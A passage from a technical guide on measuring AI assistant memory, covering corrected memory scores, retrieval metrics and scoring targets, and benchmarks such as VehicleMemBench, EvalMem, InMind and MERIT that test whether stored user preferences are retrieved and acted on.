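The controls can also expose faults in the test itself. Before its main experiments, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* required accuracy to fall to the floor without memory and to recover with the correct evidence. Adding more errors to the store had to cause more damage, and the gap between floor and ceiling had to be at least 50 points for every type of question. These checks caught four bugs, including cut-off answers and saved responses that the software reused instead of repeating a run. Reused responses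 make repeated runs look perfectly consistent, which is easy to mistake for a good sign.

### The memory score and its correction for guessing

Chen and colleagues define the memory score as the success rate with the system's own memory divided by the success rate with gold memory. For Gemini-3-Pro-Preview with recursive summaries, this is 64.80 / 90.60 = 0.72.

But Gemini also succeeded on 19.43% of requests with no memory at all. A system with a permanently empty store would thus score 19.43 / 90.60 = 0.21, although it remembers nothing. Subtracting the no-memory result from both figures fixes this:

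corrected memory score = (own memory − no memory) / (gold memory − no memory)

For Gemini, this gives (64.80 − 19.43) / (90.60 − 19.43) = 45.37 / 71.17 = 0.64. An empty store scores 0 and perfect memory scores 1. Cheng and colleagues use a formula of the same form for AMemGym, with random guessing as the floor. That works for their multiple-choice questions because the chance of a lucky guess is easy to calculate. In the car, the no-memory run is the better floor because models guess sensible defaults rather than random settings.

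The correction matters more for some models than others. The table applies it to recursive summaries, using the success rates Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Own memory | Gold memory | No memory | Memory score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 81.6% | 13.2% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 60.6% | 83.6% | 17.2% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 64.8% | 90.6% | 19.4% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
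| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 9.2% | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Gemini completed the most requests, but GPT-5 achieved a larger share of what gold memory made possible. Gemini's lead therefore comes partly from better guesses and better handling of the car. The small differences between Gemini and Qwen3-Max shouldn't be given much weight. Gemini's no-memory result is also consistent with 494 requests instead of 500, though the missing six could change its corrected score by at most about 0.01.

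The uncorrected ratio is misleading on benchmarks where models score well without memory. The best memory system in MemPABench selected the right setting 59.2% of the time, compared with 99.0% when Li and colleagues gave the model the correct preference. The uncorrected ratio is 0.60, but it falls to 0.19 after subtracting from both scores the 49.6% that models reached without memory.

The corrected score assumes that memory never makes the model fail a request it would have guessed correctly. A store that wrongly records "blue" can cause such a failure if the model would have correctly guessed white. The score can also be negative. For one MemPABench user, GPT-5.6-Sol chose the right setting in 34.5% of probes with the memory system MemOS and 39.3% without memory, which gives −0.08. The difference is only four probes out of 84, so it could be due to chance. Testers should publish the three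 underlying success rates with every memory score, so that readers can tell a poor memory from a benchmark that leaves little room above the floor.

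## Measuring whether the right memory is retrieved

To test whether a search finds the right record, a tester saves the list of records each search returns in the query phase and scores that list separately from what the assistant does with it. This needs its own test because checks on the store don't cover it. The usual metrics for scoring the list come from research on search engines.

### Recall, precision and rank

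Suppose Gary says "get the car ready for tonight's drive". Three stored records apply: he wants a white panel at night, a dim panel after dark and a heated seat in the evening. The search returns five records, including the two about the panel but not the one about the seat.

| Rank | Record | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora likes a warm cabin at night | No |
| 2 | Gary wants a white panel at night | Yes |
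| 3 | Gary drives to choir practice on Thursday evenings | No |
| 4 | Gary wants the panel dim after dark | Yes |
| 5 | Nora wants her seat heating off | No |

Recall at k is the share of the needed records that appear among the first k results. Here recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are needed, so precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40.

Neither number changes if the five records swap places. A rank-weighted score such as nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does change. A needed record at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 at the top, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4. The tester adds up these values and divides by the total for an ideal list, which has all the needed records at the top:

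nDCG at 5 = (0.63 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) = 1.06 / 2.13 = 0.50

If the two panel records had come first and second, nDCG would have been 1.63 / 2.13, or 0.77, with the same recall and precision.

Recall matters most in a preference test, because the assistant can't act on a record it never receives. But a system could get perfect recall by returning its entire store. In *EvalMem*, across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, the share of answerable questions for which the search returned all the needed facts rose from 32.9% with one result to 71.8% with 20. Accuracy, however, peaked at 68.1% with eight to ten results and fell to 65.9% with 20, as irrelevant text increasingly outweighed the evidence. Testers should therefore report both recall and precision, and always state the number of results returned (k).

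The highest possible precision depends on how many records a request requires. If it requires only one, precision at 5 can't exceed 0.20. Precision scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks whose requests require different numbers of records.

In VehicleMemBench, the assistant chooses its own search words and may search several times, so the list to score is everything its searches returned for one request. For a recursive summary, recall is the share of needed preferences that the summary contains.

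### Which stored form counts as a hit

To compute any of these scores, the tester has to know which records should be retrieved. A benchmark's answer key usually points to a turn in the dialogue, such as Gary's remark on day 9 that blue bothers his eyes and white is better. The system may have stored that remark word for word, rewritten it as a record such as "Gary: white panel at night", or done both. If the search returns only the rewritten record, a scorer that looks for the original turn counts a miss, even though the assistant has the information it needs.

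Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, call this choice the scoring target and compare three versions:

- Raw gives credit only for the original turn.
- Source gives credit for the original turn or any record made from it.
- Canonical gives credit only for the rewritten records made from it.

The first 60 results of each search were saved, and the same lists were rescored under each target, so the stores and searches stayed the same. The table shows nDCG at 60 for two memory systems.

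| Benchmark | Target | Mem0 | MemoryOS | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Raw | 0.275 | 0.434 | MemoryOS |
| LoCoMo | Source | 0.663 | 0.579 | Mem0 |
| LoCoMo | Canonical | 0.617 | 0.409 | Mem0 |
| LongMemEval-S | Raw | 0.567 | 0.231 | Mem0 |
| LongMemEval-S | Source | 0.717 | 0.812 | MemoryOS |
| LongMemEval-S | Canonical | 0.435 | 0.730 | MemoryOS |

The winner changes with the target on both benchmarks, in opposite directions. LongMemEval-S is the version of LongMemEval with shorter histories. In the main experiments, which used the researchers' own store and four search methods, switching the target from Raw to Canonical changed nDCG on 83.4% to 94.0% of the questions that could be scored with both targets. Searches get more hits with the broader Source target because more records are eligible, but the number of extra records explained only about 14% of the variation in the gain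 over Raw.

The choice of scoring rule also affects design decisions. In one comparison with keyword search, a store with at most one extracted fact per turn scored better than a store with up to five under Raw and Canonical, but worse under Source. A developer could pay for a lot of extraction, or very little, because of a scoring rule that the benchmark report never mentions.

A broad target can also count records that lack the answer. For example, "Gary and Nora discussed the panel on day 9" comes from the right turn but doesn't contain the colour. Panthi and Abdelfattah examined 1,902 cases in which the results lacked the original turn but included a rewritten record made from it. By majority vote of five language models, 29.2% of the credited records fully supported the answer, 39.6% partly supported it, and 31.2% did not support it. They had first checked the marking scheme on 115 cases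 that a person had also labelled.

They advise matching the target to what the deployed system gives its model. For rewritten records, they recommend Canonical, with Raw also reported as a stricter figure. For original turns, they recommend Raw. For preferences, it is simpler to score the content of the retrieved memories. *MemFail* gives an LLM judge the preference, the search query and the retrieved memories, and asks whether the specific preference can be clearly identified, even if paraphrased. This works for any storage format, as long as the tester states the preference and the condition under which it applies.

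### Three checks for every question

Scoring the search alone leaves the other steps untested. *EvalMem* checks all of them for each question with three LLM-based components called examiners.

| Examiner | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The needed facts and the system's whole store | Whether a record states the fact correctly |
| Retrieval | The needed facts and the results of the system's own search | Whether the results contain all the needed facts in usable form |
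| Generation | The correct evidence, taken from the benchmark | Whether the model can answer from it |

Retrieved evidence counts as usable if it appears among the first five results and makes up at least 20% of the retrieved text. If a fact is missing from the store, *EvalMem* attributes the error only to storage, since no search could have returned the fact. A wrong answer can still have several causes, because the search may miss the relevant record and the model may also fail when given that record directly.

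The encoding examiner must run its own search of the store. If that search misses a record, the examiner reports that the system never stored the fact, which misclassifies a retrieval fault as a storage fault. To measure this risk, the researchers stored all the LoCoMo dialogue turn by turn, so the store had to contain the evidence for all 1,540 answerable questions. They then counted how often different searches found that evidence.

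| Search method | Using the question only | Using the question and the needed fact |
|---|---|---|
| One similarity search | 70.2% | 88.7% |
| Several searches, reranked, for up to four rounds | 81.6% | 95.6% |

An examiner using the simplest search would have reported nearly 30% of the stored evidence as missing. Adding the needed fact to the search query would be unfair for a system that has to answer the question, but an examiner only has to establish whether the fact is stored. These figures come from a store of original conversation turns, so the examiner may do better or worse on rewritten records. For a store as small as a few dozen car settings, a judge can read every record instead of searching.

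The table below gives the average results for seven memory systems, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Retrieval defects | Encoding defects | Generation defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 68.1% | 22.1% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| LongMemEval-S | 73.4% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 60.8% | 25.9% | 9.7% | 5.0% |

Each defect rate is a percentage of all questions, although only wrong answers can have defects. The three LoCoMo rates add up to 36.3%, more than the 31.9% of answers that were wrong, because some answers have more than one defect.

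The 22.1% retrieval figure for LoCoMo includes four kinds of defect: stored facts that the search missed (12.0% of questions), evidence ranked too low (3.8%), evidence diluted by irrelevant text (4.4%) and misleading records returned for questions with no answer in the dialogue (2.0%). The thresholds for "too low" and "diluted" are partly a matter of judgement, and moving them would change the total. But the missed facts alone outnumber all the storage defects, so retrieval remains the largest source of error.

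Using a stronger model, GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, reduced generation defects on LoCoMo by 29% but retrieval defects by only 9%. An extra search index built from each system's own records, with no added facts, reduced retrieval defects by 3.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average. A better search could therefore find some of the stored facts that were missed, though this index recovered only a small part of the retrieval loss.

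### Three ways to write and three ways to search

*EvalMem* diagnoses finished systems, which differ in both how they write memories and how they search them. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (March 2026) varied the two separately, combining three ways of writing with three ways of searching. The writing methods were storing raw chunks of three turns, extracting facts in the style of Mem0, and summarising each session in a paragraph. The search methods were cosine similarity, which compares embeddings; BM25, which scores keyword matches; and a hybrid that takes ten candidates from each and has GPT-5.2 choose the best five. In every combination, GPT-5-mini answered the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions from five retrieved items.

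| Stored as | Cosine similarity | BM25 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

The paper concludes that the search method changed accuracy by 14 to 23 points and the write method by 3 to 8. The ranges in its table are wider, at 10.6 to 27.9 points for the search method within a row and 7.8 to 13.3 for the write method within a column. Averaged over the other factor, the difference is 20.1 points for search and 6.4 for writing, so the search method still has the larger effect.

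This result depends heavily on BM25, however, because keyword search alone performed much worse. Moving from cosine similarity to hybrid search gained only 3.2 to 5.1 points, less than the 7.8-point gap between the best and worst write methods under either type of search. In this study, a developer who already used embeddings would have gained more by choosing the right write method than by adding hybrid search.

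Raw chunks beat extracted facts under all three search methods and needed no model calls to store. Part of their advantage may come from the fixed limit of five items, since five chunks of dialogue usually contain more text than five one-sentence facts. A comparison with the same number of tokens would settle this. The study also used only one benchmark and one backbone model, and it tested simplified imitations of Mem0 and MemGPT instead of the products themselves. Its failure counts combine facts that were never stored with facts that were stored but not retrieved, so they don't measure how much each write method lost.

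Newer work also supports using raw dialogue. Cai and colleagues built Threader, which divides the original conversation into segments by topic without rewriting it. On PersonaMem, a personalisation benchmark with long sessions, it scored 4.5% higher in relative terms than the best of seven rivals with one answering model and 7.3% higher with another. They tested their own system, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

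### Why preferences are harder to find than facts

A LoCoMo question often resembles the passage that answers it. For example, a question about where Amara grew up will probably match a sentence about her hometown. But a request that depends on a preference may have nothing in common with the record of that preference. If a user asks for a picnic plan, the assistant should remember that pollen gives them hay fever, but a note about pollen does not resemble a picnic request. Gary's panel request is easier to match because the request and the record both contain the word "panel", while "My eyes are tired tonight" would be harder to match.

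*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) isolates this problem in a benchmark called InMind. In one task, the user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions it. The search has to choose records before the language model receives any, so the model's knowledge of almond flour can't guide the choice.

Each of the 125 tasks has a direct question ("what am I allergic to?") and an indirect request. The relevant fact appears in the middle of a long history, followed by 38 more sessions. A judge that never sees the final answer checks whether the fact reached the model. The table gives the ranges for six memory systems, each tested with a small and a large embedding model.

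| Measure | Six memory systems | Fact placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question answered correctly | 76.0–100% | Not tested |
| Needed fact retrieved for the indirect request | 0.8–12.0% | 100% |
| Indirect request handled correctly | 3.2–14.4% | 84.0% |

The systems had stored the facts and the model could use them, but the search rarely retrieved them. An embedding model with eight times as many dimensions raised retrieval for every system, but none exceeded 12.0%. A system that could search repeatedly, for up to fifteen steps, retrieved the fact in at most 11.2% of tasks. To find the allergy, it would have had to identify almonds as relevant and then search for nuts.

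Some answers were correct even though the system had not retrieved the stored fact. HippoRAG 2, one of the six systems, retrieved the fact in 0.8% of the tasks with the small embedding model but handled 8.8% of the requests correctly, perhaps because the language model sometimes mentions allergens anyway.

The benchmark deliberately tests a worst case. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request looked too similar, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often retrieval works in everyday use. Most tasks also concern health or safety, where mistakes are easier to judge than in matters of taste.

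When the researchers skipped the search and put a profile of at most 200 lines in every prompt, the model handled 68.8% of the indirect requests correctly. Such a profile suits a car assistant, which has few settings to remember, and the recursive summary in VehicleMemBench is a version of it. A profile would work less well for an assistant with years of notes, because not all the facts would fit.

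*Locomo-Plus* (2026) takes a similar approach with goals, values and states of mind that a speaker reveals indirectly. *JustMem* (2026) reports that rival memory systems scored 33 to 50 points lower on 401 *Locomo-Plus* questions than on LoCoMo, while the paper's own system scored 17 points lower. Search isn't the only cause, since *T-Mem* (2026) reports that commercial models that read the whole history without search still dropped by about 45 points.

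Models differ in how well they connect old information to a new request. *EverMemBench* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions about group chats at work, including a set on whether the assistant brings up relevant history when someone proposes a plan. With the full history, GPT-4.1-mini got 25.1% of these right and Gemini-3-Flash 98.4%. With only the relevant passages, they got 86.7% and 98.1%. When memory systems supplied the passages, GPT-4.1-mini got 37.0% to 54.1%, better than with the full history, while Gemini did worse, at 82.4% to 90.2%. Most of the researchers work for a company that makes one of the tested systems, though these figures don't favour it in particular.

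A tester who knows the right answer can measure how useful a record is instead of how similar it looks. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, define the value of a past turn c for a request q with correct answer a as

value(c) = log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, with and without the turn. If the model chooses white for Gary's panel with probability 0.2 on its own and 0.8 after reading his remark from day 9, the remark is worth log 4, or about 1.39. A turn about Nora's job interview leaves the probability at 0.2 and is worth nothing, and a turn that says "blue" may have a negative value.

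Qin and colleagues trained a model to pick out useful conversation turns. In one of their examples, a user asks for a recommendation, and an embedding search returns the user's general reflections on creativity instead of the useful turn, a recent remark about taking up nature recording. On a set of questions that require inferring a preference, the model scored 8.76 points higher than a version trained on similarity labels. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the advantage may be smaller on other questions.

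The value also depends on the model that computes it, and it measures one turn at a time. If Gary's colour and its condition are in separate turns, each turn may look useless alone. A simpler check is to ask about each preference twice, once directly and once through an ordinary request that doesn't name it, and report recall separately. A system that finds "white at night" only when someone asks for Gary's favourite panel colour will score much higher on the direct questions. Even when assistants retrieve a preference, they often fail to act on it.

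## Testing whether a stored preference changes what the assistant does

Suppose Gary asks "what colour do I like the panel at night?" and the assistant correctly answers white. He then says "set the panel for tonight's drive", and the assistant raises the brightness but leaves the panel blue. The assistant would pass a test that only asked questions, and it would fail one that only made requests, without the second test showing that it could recall the right colour. Feng and colleagues, whose benchmark words each preference in three ways, therefore test every preference with both a question and a request.

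### A question and a request for the same preference

GPT-5 wrote both tests for each of the 1,000 preferences. For a user with a pollen allergy, the question is whether the user has any seasonal allergies, and the request is for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic. The request may not mention the preference, but a reply that takes it into account should differ noticeably from one that doesn't. The procedure is as follows:

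1. Feed in the user's conversations one at a time, and let the system build its store in its own way.
2. Ask the question in a new session. GPT-5, acting as LLM judge, decides whether the answer contains the preference.
3. Make the request in another new session, so that the question can't remind the assistant of the preference.
4. Give the same request to the same backbone model with no memory.
5. Show the judge both replies. The assistant passes only if its reply reflects the preference in a way that the no-memory reply doesn't.

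Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems: four models given the whole conversation history in the prompt, four plain searches over the conversations, and eight memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and Letta. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies for all the searches and memory systems, so differences among those twelve systems come from the memory.

Step 5 counts a sensible default that happens to match the user's preference as a failure, because the no-memory reply contains the same default, whereas VehicleMemBench counts it as a success. The comparison therefore understates how often the assistant uses stored preferences when those preferences agree with ordinary advice. The judge was also shown which reply came from the system with memory, which could have biased it in that system's favor. When Feng and colleagues hid this information for 200 comparisons, ten verdicts changed, five in each direction.

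### Working out the utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of correctly remembered preferences that the assistant also acts on:

utilisation rate = N(passed both tests) / [N(passed both tests) + N(passed the question, failed the request)]

The calculation includes only preferences that the assistant could recall. When users had stated their preferences explicitly, Mem0 answered 977 of the 1,000 questions correctly and acted on 704 of those 977 preferences, or 72.1%. The rate was 45.6% (141/309) for preferences mentioned incidentally and 46.3% (242/523) for those the system had to infer. The published figure for Mem0, 54.6%, is the average of these three rates. Adding up the counts first gives 60.1% (1,087/1,809), because the explicit preferences then carry more weight. A test report should state which method it uses.

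The table shows the rates for five systems. Some of the figures combine the paper's separate results for five types of preference.

| System | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history in the prompt | 20.0% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o, whole history in the prompt | 37.9% | 28.5% | 30.0% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history in the prompt | 71.9% | 47.1% | 52.2% | 57.0% |
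| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history in the prompt | 82.2% | 50.8% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 72.1% | 45.6% | 46.3% | 54.6% |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the best average, but it acted on only about two-thirds of what it remembered. Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 16.3% to 54.6%, although the same model wrote the replies in both cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that a memory system helps by presenting the information in a form the model can act on. A short list of facts is probably easier to apply than 30,000 tokens of chat.

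However, GPT-4o-mini's 16.3% may not reflect any use of memory. The paper's percentages also show how often each system passed the request for preferences it had failed to recall. GPT-4o-mini passed the request for 11 of the 91 incidental preferences it recalled (12.1%) and 133 of the 909 it didn't (14.6%). For explicit preferences, the two rates were 20.0% and 19.0%. Recalling a preference made almost no difference to whether the reply reflected it. The history may have influenced some replies even though the model couldn't answer the recall question, or two replies may sometimes differ by chance in a way that satisfies the judge. A tester can measure the effect of chance by giving the assistant another user's store and counting how often it still passes.

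The rate is also unreliable for systems that recall few preferences. For one type of preference that users mentioned incidentally, Zep has the highest rate of any memory system, 50%, but it recalled only four such preferences and acted on two.

Health preferences had the lowest utilisation rate on average. GPT-4o acted on 15.5% of the health preferences it remembered, compared with 38.4% of the preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user's background. Feng and colleagues argue that applying health information takes an extra step, such as connecting a pollen allergy with an outdoor picnic. Health ranked lowest for 11 of the 16 systems, but it ranked highest for Claude, at 71.3%, and second for Gemini. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies for 13 of the 16 systems, so the result may mostly reflect that model's behaviour.

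### Giving the model the conversation, then the preference itself

In 722 cases, Mem0 answered the question correctly but failed the request. To find out why, Feng and colleagues reran these requests with GPT-4o-mini under two conditions. They call these oracle runs because the tester supplies information that the system would normally have to find.

- Oracle chunk: the prompt contains the original conversation in which the user revealed the preference. If the model now passes, the failure counts as a retrieval failure.
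- Oracle preference: the prompt contains the preference itself, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the model passes only in this run, the failure counts as a comprehension failure, because the model couldn't draw the preference out of the conversation. If it fails here too, it is an application failure.

| How the user expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
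|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Incidentally | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Inferentially | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Total | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Retrieval was the main problem for explicit preferences, even though Mem0 had just retrieved the same preferences when answering the questions. The picnic request resembles the stored record much less than the question does. For the other two kinds of preference, the model usually failed even when given the right conversation.

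The share of failures attributed to retrieval is probably too low. If Mem0's search missed the pollen record and GPT-4o-mini then failed to notice the allergy in the original conversation, the case counts as a comprehension failure, although the search also failed. The oracle chunk also replaces Mem0's short record with raw dialogue, which is harder to interpret. A third run with the system's own record in the prompt would fix both problems. For Gary, the tester would supply the store's entry for the night panel in the first run, his conversation from day 9 in the second, and the sentence "Gary wants a white panel at night" in the third.

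### Comparing the end state with the correct one

In VehicleMemBench, a program compares the car's final settings with the correct ones, so the benchmark needs no LLM judge. Chen and colleagues' main score, exact state match, is 1 if every setting matches and 0 otherwise, though a few text settings allow approximate matches.

One wrong setting out of three gives the same exact-match score as doing nothing, so they also calculate two F1 scores. Let Δ_ref be the set of settings that the reference solution changes and Δ_pred the set that the assistant changes. Then

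TP_field = the number of settings in both sets

TP_value = the number of settings in both sets that also have the correct value

For each, precision is TP / |Δ_pred|, recall is TP / |Δ_ref|, and F1 combines them as before.

Suppose Gary says "get the car ready for tonight's drive", and the right result is a white panel at 30% brightness and a heated seat. The assistant makes the panel white, sets the brightness to 50% and makes an unwanted change by raising the cabin temperature.

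| Setting | Reference | Assistant | Right setting? | Right value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel colour | White | White | Yes | Yes |
| Panel brightness | 30% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Seat heating | On | Unchanged | Missed | Missed |
| Cabin temperature | Unchanged | 24°C | No | No |

Both sets contain three settings. TP_field is 2, so field-level precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. TP_value is 1, so value-level precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33. Exact state match is 0. Field-level F1 measures whether the assistant changed the right settings, and value-level F1 measures whether it changed them to the right values.

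| Model | Memory | Exact state match | Field-level F1 | Value-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Gold memory | 90.6% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Recursive summary | 64.8% | 84.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Key-value store | 57.4% | 80.4% | 75.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Gold memory | 85.4% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Recursive summary | 59.0% | 82.8% | 77.2% |
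| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Key-value store | 26.6% | 58.6% | 49.3% |

Doubao-Seed-1.6's two F1 scores are less than 2 points apart with gold memory and more than 9 points apart with the key-value store. Chen and colleagues conclude that the memories often preserve which device a preference concerns but lose the exact value. In Gary's case, a store might likewise record that he cares about the panel's colour at night but still hold "blue".

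The end state doesn't show why a setting is wrong. Chen and colleagues inspected the memory systems' failures by hand and attributed 63.9% to memory errors, in which the assistant lacked the preference or relied on an outdated one. The rest were unnecessary calls, incorrect calls and incomplete execution. Incomplete execution includes both cases where the assistant forgot a step and cases where it retrieved a preference but neglected it, so the analysis gives no separate figure for failures to use a retrieved preference.

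### Tracing a remembered value into the tool call

MERIT, the benchmark by Mishra and Mishra, does give a figure, because it checks what the agent retrieved before acting. The figure is for its hardest tasks, such as issuing a refund whose amount changed in an earlier episode.

Delta scoring determines whether the agent succeeded. In value tracing, a program then checks whether a correct value that appears in the retrieved memories also appears in the arguments of the agent's tool calls. For Gary, the program would look for "white" in the search results and then in the call that sets the panel's colour. The ignore rate is the share of cases in which the agent retrieved every value it needed but left at least one out of its calls.

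With embedding search and gpt-4.1-mini, the current value was among the retrieved memories in 55 final tasks that followed an update. The agent acted on it in 30 of them and ignored it in 25 (45%). An earlier version with a cruder keyword search gave an ignore rate of 53%. The scoring program undercounts use because it misses values that the agent has reformatted. For example, it would miss a panel colour sent as a numeric code instead of the word "white". A human annotator agreed with the program on 93 of 100 cases, and in the other seven the agent had used the value but the program missed it. The true ignore rate is therefore probably somewhat below 45%.

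The search also returned outdated values alongside the current ones, with no dates. Some agents averaged the two amounts, some asked the user, and some picked the old one. If Gary's assistant retrieved both "blue" and "white" and chose blue, MERIT would record that it had ignored "white". The 45% therefore includes both cases where the assistant neglected a memory and cases where it failed to tell which of two memories was current.

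Memory stores that replace the old value avoid this confusion. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates on tasks with updated facts across the benchmark's three domains.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over past episodes | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each episode | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
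| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |

Embedding search was also the least consistent design. In customer support, three gpt-4.1-mini runs that differed only in random seed succeeded in 45%, 75% and 90% of cases. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse with embedding search in that domain, succeeding in 75% of cases, compared with 100% for the other two designs.

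Agents also failed to use facts that did not conflict with any outdated ones. In tasks that needed several facts at once, an agent with the complete transcript of earlier episodes failed to use some of the facts in up to half of the cases. Mishra and Mishra report that agents tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task. Gary's assistant might likewise set the panel, which he mentions, but leave his seat unheated, even though he wants it heated on evening drives.

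Models sometimes remember a change but deliberately decline to act on it. Claude Opus 4.8, with the full transcript, succeeded in 75% of the updated refund tasks, compared with 100% for the three models in the main experiment. It quoted the agreed amount correctly but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the evidence for the change was its own messages repeating what the user had said. A bank or a shop might well prefer this behaviour. A tester can separate caution from forgetting by comparing each model with its own result on the full transcript.

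### What other benchmarks count as use

Four benchmarks, three of them recent, define use of a stored preference differently. One of the recent ones, *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is built from 2,500 real chatbot conversations. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system and tests it on the other two recent benchmarks, PersonaMem-v2 and VitaBench 2.0.

| Benchmark | What the assistant does | What counts as use |
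|---|---|---|
| PrefEval (2025) | Replies to a request | The reply follows the user's preference |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Helps with emails, translation, writing and other everyday requests | It picks the right answer from several options, or writes a reply that an LLM judge scores |
| AlpsBench | Replies to a question after a long conversation | An LLM judge finds that the reply meets the criterion for one of five abilities |
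| VitaBench 2.0 | Places delivery, in-store and travel orders through tools | An LLM judge finds that its actions meet the task's rubric |

Feng and colleagues point out that some benchmarks, including PrefEval, test behaviour without separately checking whether the model remembers the preference. A failure could therefore mean that the model forgot the preference or that it remembered it but did not act on it.

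AlpsBench tests five abilities: applying facts about the user, following implied preferences, distinguishing real facts from role-play, respecting earlier constraints and responding with suitable emotion. A memory system can improve one and worsen another. The table compares GPT-4.1-mini reading the conversation directly with the same model using two memory systems.

| Ability | Conversation in the prompt | EverMemOS | Mem0 |
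|---|---|---|---|
| Applying facts about the user | 41.1% | 72.5% | 25.6% |
| Following implied preferences | 50.1% | 78.9% | 41.2% |
| Distinguishing real facts from role-play | 26.0% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| Respecting constraints | 79.0% | 72.7% | 79.9% |
| Emotional response in English, out of 5 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 1.88 |

Mem0 more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate in the paired tests, but here it lowered four of the five scores. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in model, history and marking. GPT-4.1-mini may have handled these conversations well enough that Mem0's omissions hurt its scores more than the shorter prompt helped. A result about preference use on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

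VitaBench 2.0 runs each of its 771 tasks four times. With no memory, the agent Qwen3.5-397B-A17B earned an average reward of 0.09 out of 1. With a profile of the user's true preferences, it earned 0.33 and succeeded in all four runs on only 12% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that a profile lacks the exact product, quantity or address that an order needs. An agent that has all of these details can also make mistakes with the tools. A low VitaBench score is therefore weak evidence that an agent neglects preferences, unless the report also gives the agent's score with the true profile.

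### Why studies of questions find few failures of use

Studies based on questions suggest that models have less trouble using a memory than retrieving it, but studies based on tasks found far more failures to use one. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them, and the model had a relevant memory but still answered wrongly in 4% to 8% of all LoCoMo questions. *EvalMem* puts failures to answer from the correct evidence at 5.0% to 6.5% across three benchmarks. In the studies based on tasks, Claude neglected about a third of the preferences it remembered, and MERIT's agents ignored 45% to 53% of the updated values they retrieved.

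Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are counted. The 4% to 8% figure is a share of all questions, including those where the search had already failed. Excluding those questions raises it to between 6% and 10%. The utilisation rate counts every failure after a correct answer as a failure to act, but at least 31% of those failures for Mem0 were retrieval failures.

These differences in counting do not explain everything. Requests may also be harder than questions because the assistant has to work out which information matters, such as an allergy in the picnic example, while a question specifies what is needed. If so, the same model with the same evidence should do worse on requests than on questions. Two of the studies are similar enough to compare because both used GPT-4o-mini, gave it the right part of the conversation, and counted only cases in which the complete system had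 also failed.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant dialogue | LoCoMo questions, *EvalMem* | 6.5% of all questions |
| The relevant conversation | Requests, explicit preferences | 14.3% of remembered preferences |
| The relevant conversation | Requests, inferential preferences | 40.3% |
| The relevant conversation | Requests, incidental preferences | 48.2% |
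| The preference in one sentence | Requests, all three kinds | 6.5% |

The last four rows divide the failures in the oracle runs by the number of preferences that Mem0 had remembered. GPT-4o-mini failed more than twice as often on requests as on questions, even when the user had stated the preference openly. When the prompt contained the preference in a single sentence, the failure rate on requests fell to the same figure as for questions. The exact match is a coincidence, since the tests and denominators differ, but the pattern fits the explanation that the model can apply a preference picked out for it and has more trouble noticing on its own which part of a conversation matters.

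The full-history runs, which use no memory system, support this. GPT-4o correctly answered 99.0% of the questions about explicit preferences, but it acted on only 37.9% of the preferences it had answered correctly about, with the same history in its prompt both times. Some of the 61-point gap comes from the second test being stricter, since a reply to a request has to differ from the no-memory reply as well as reflect the preference.

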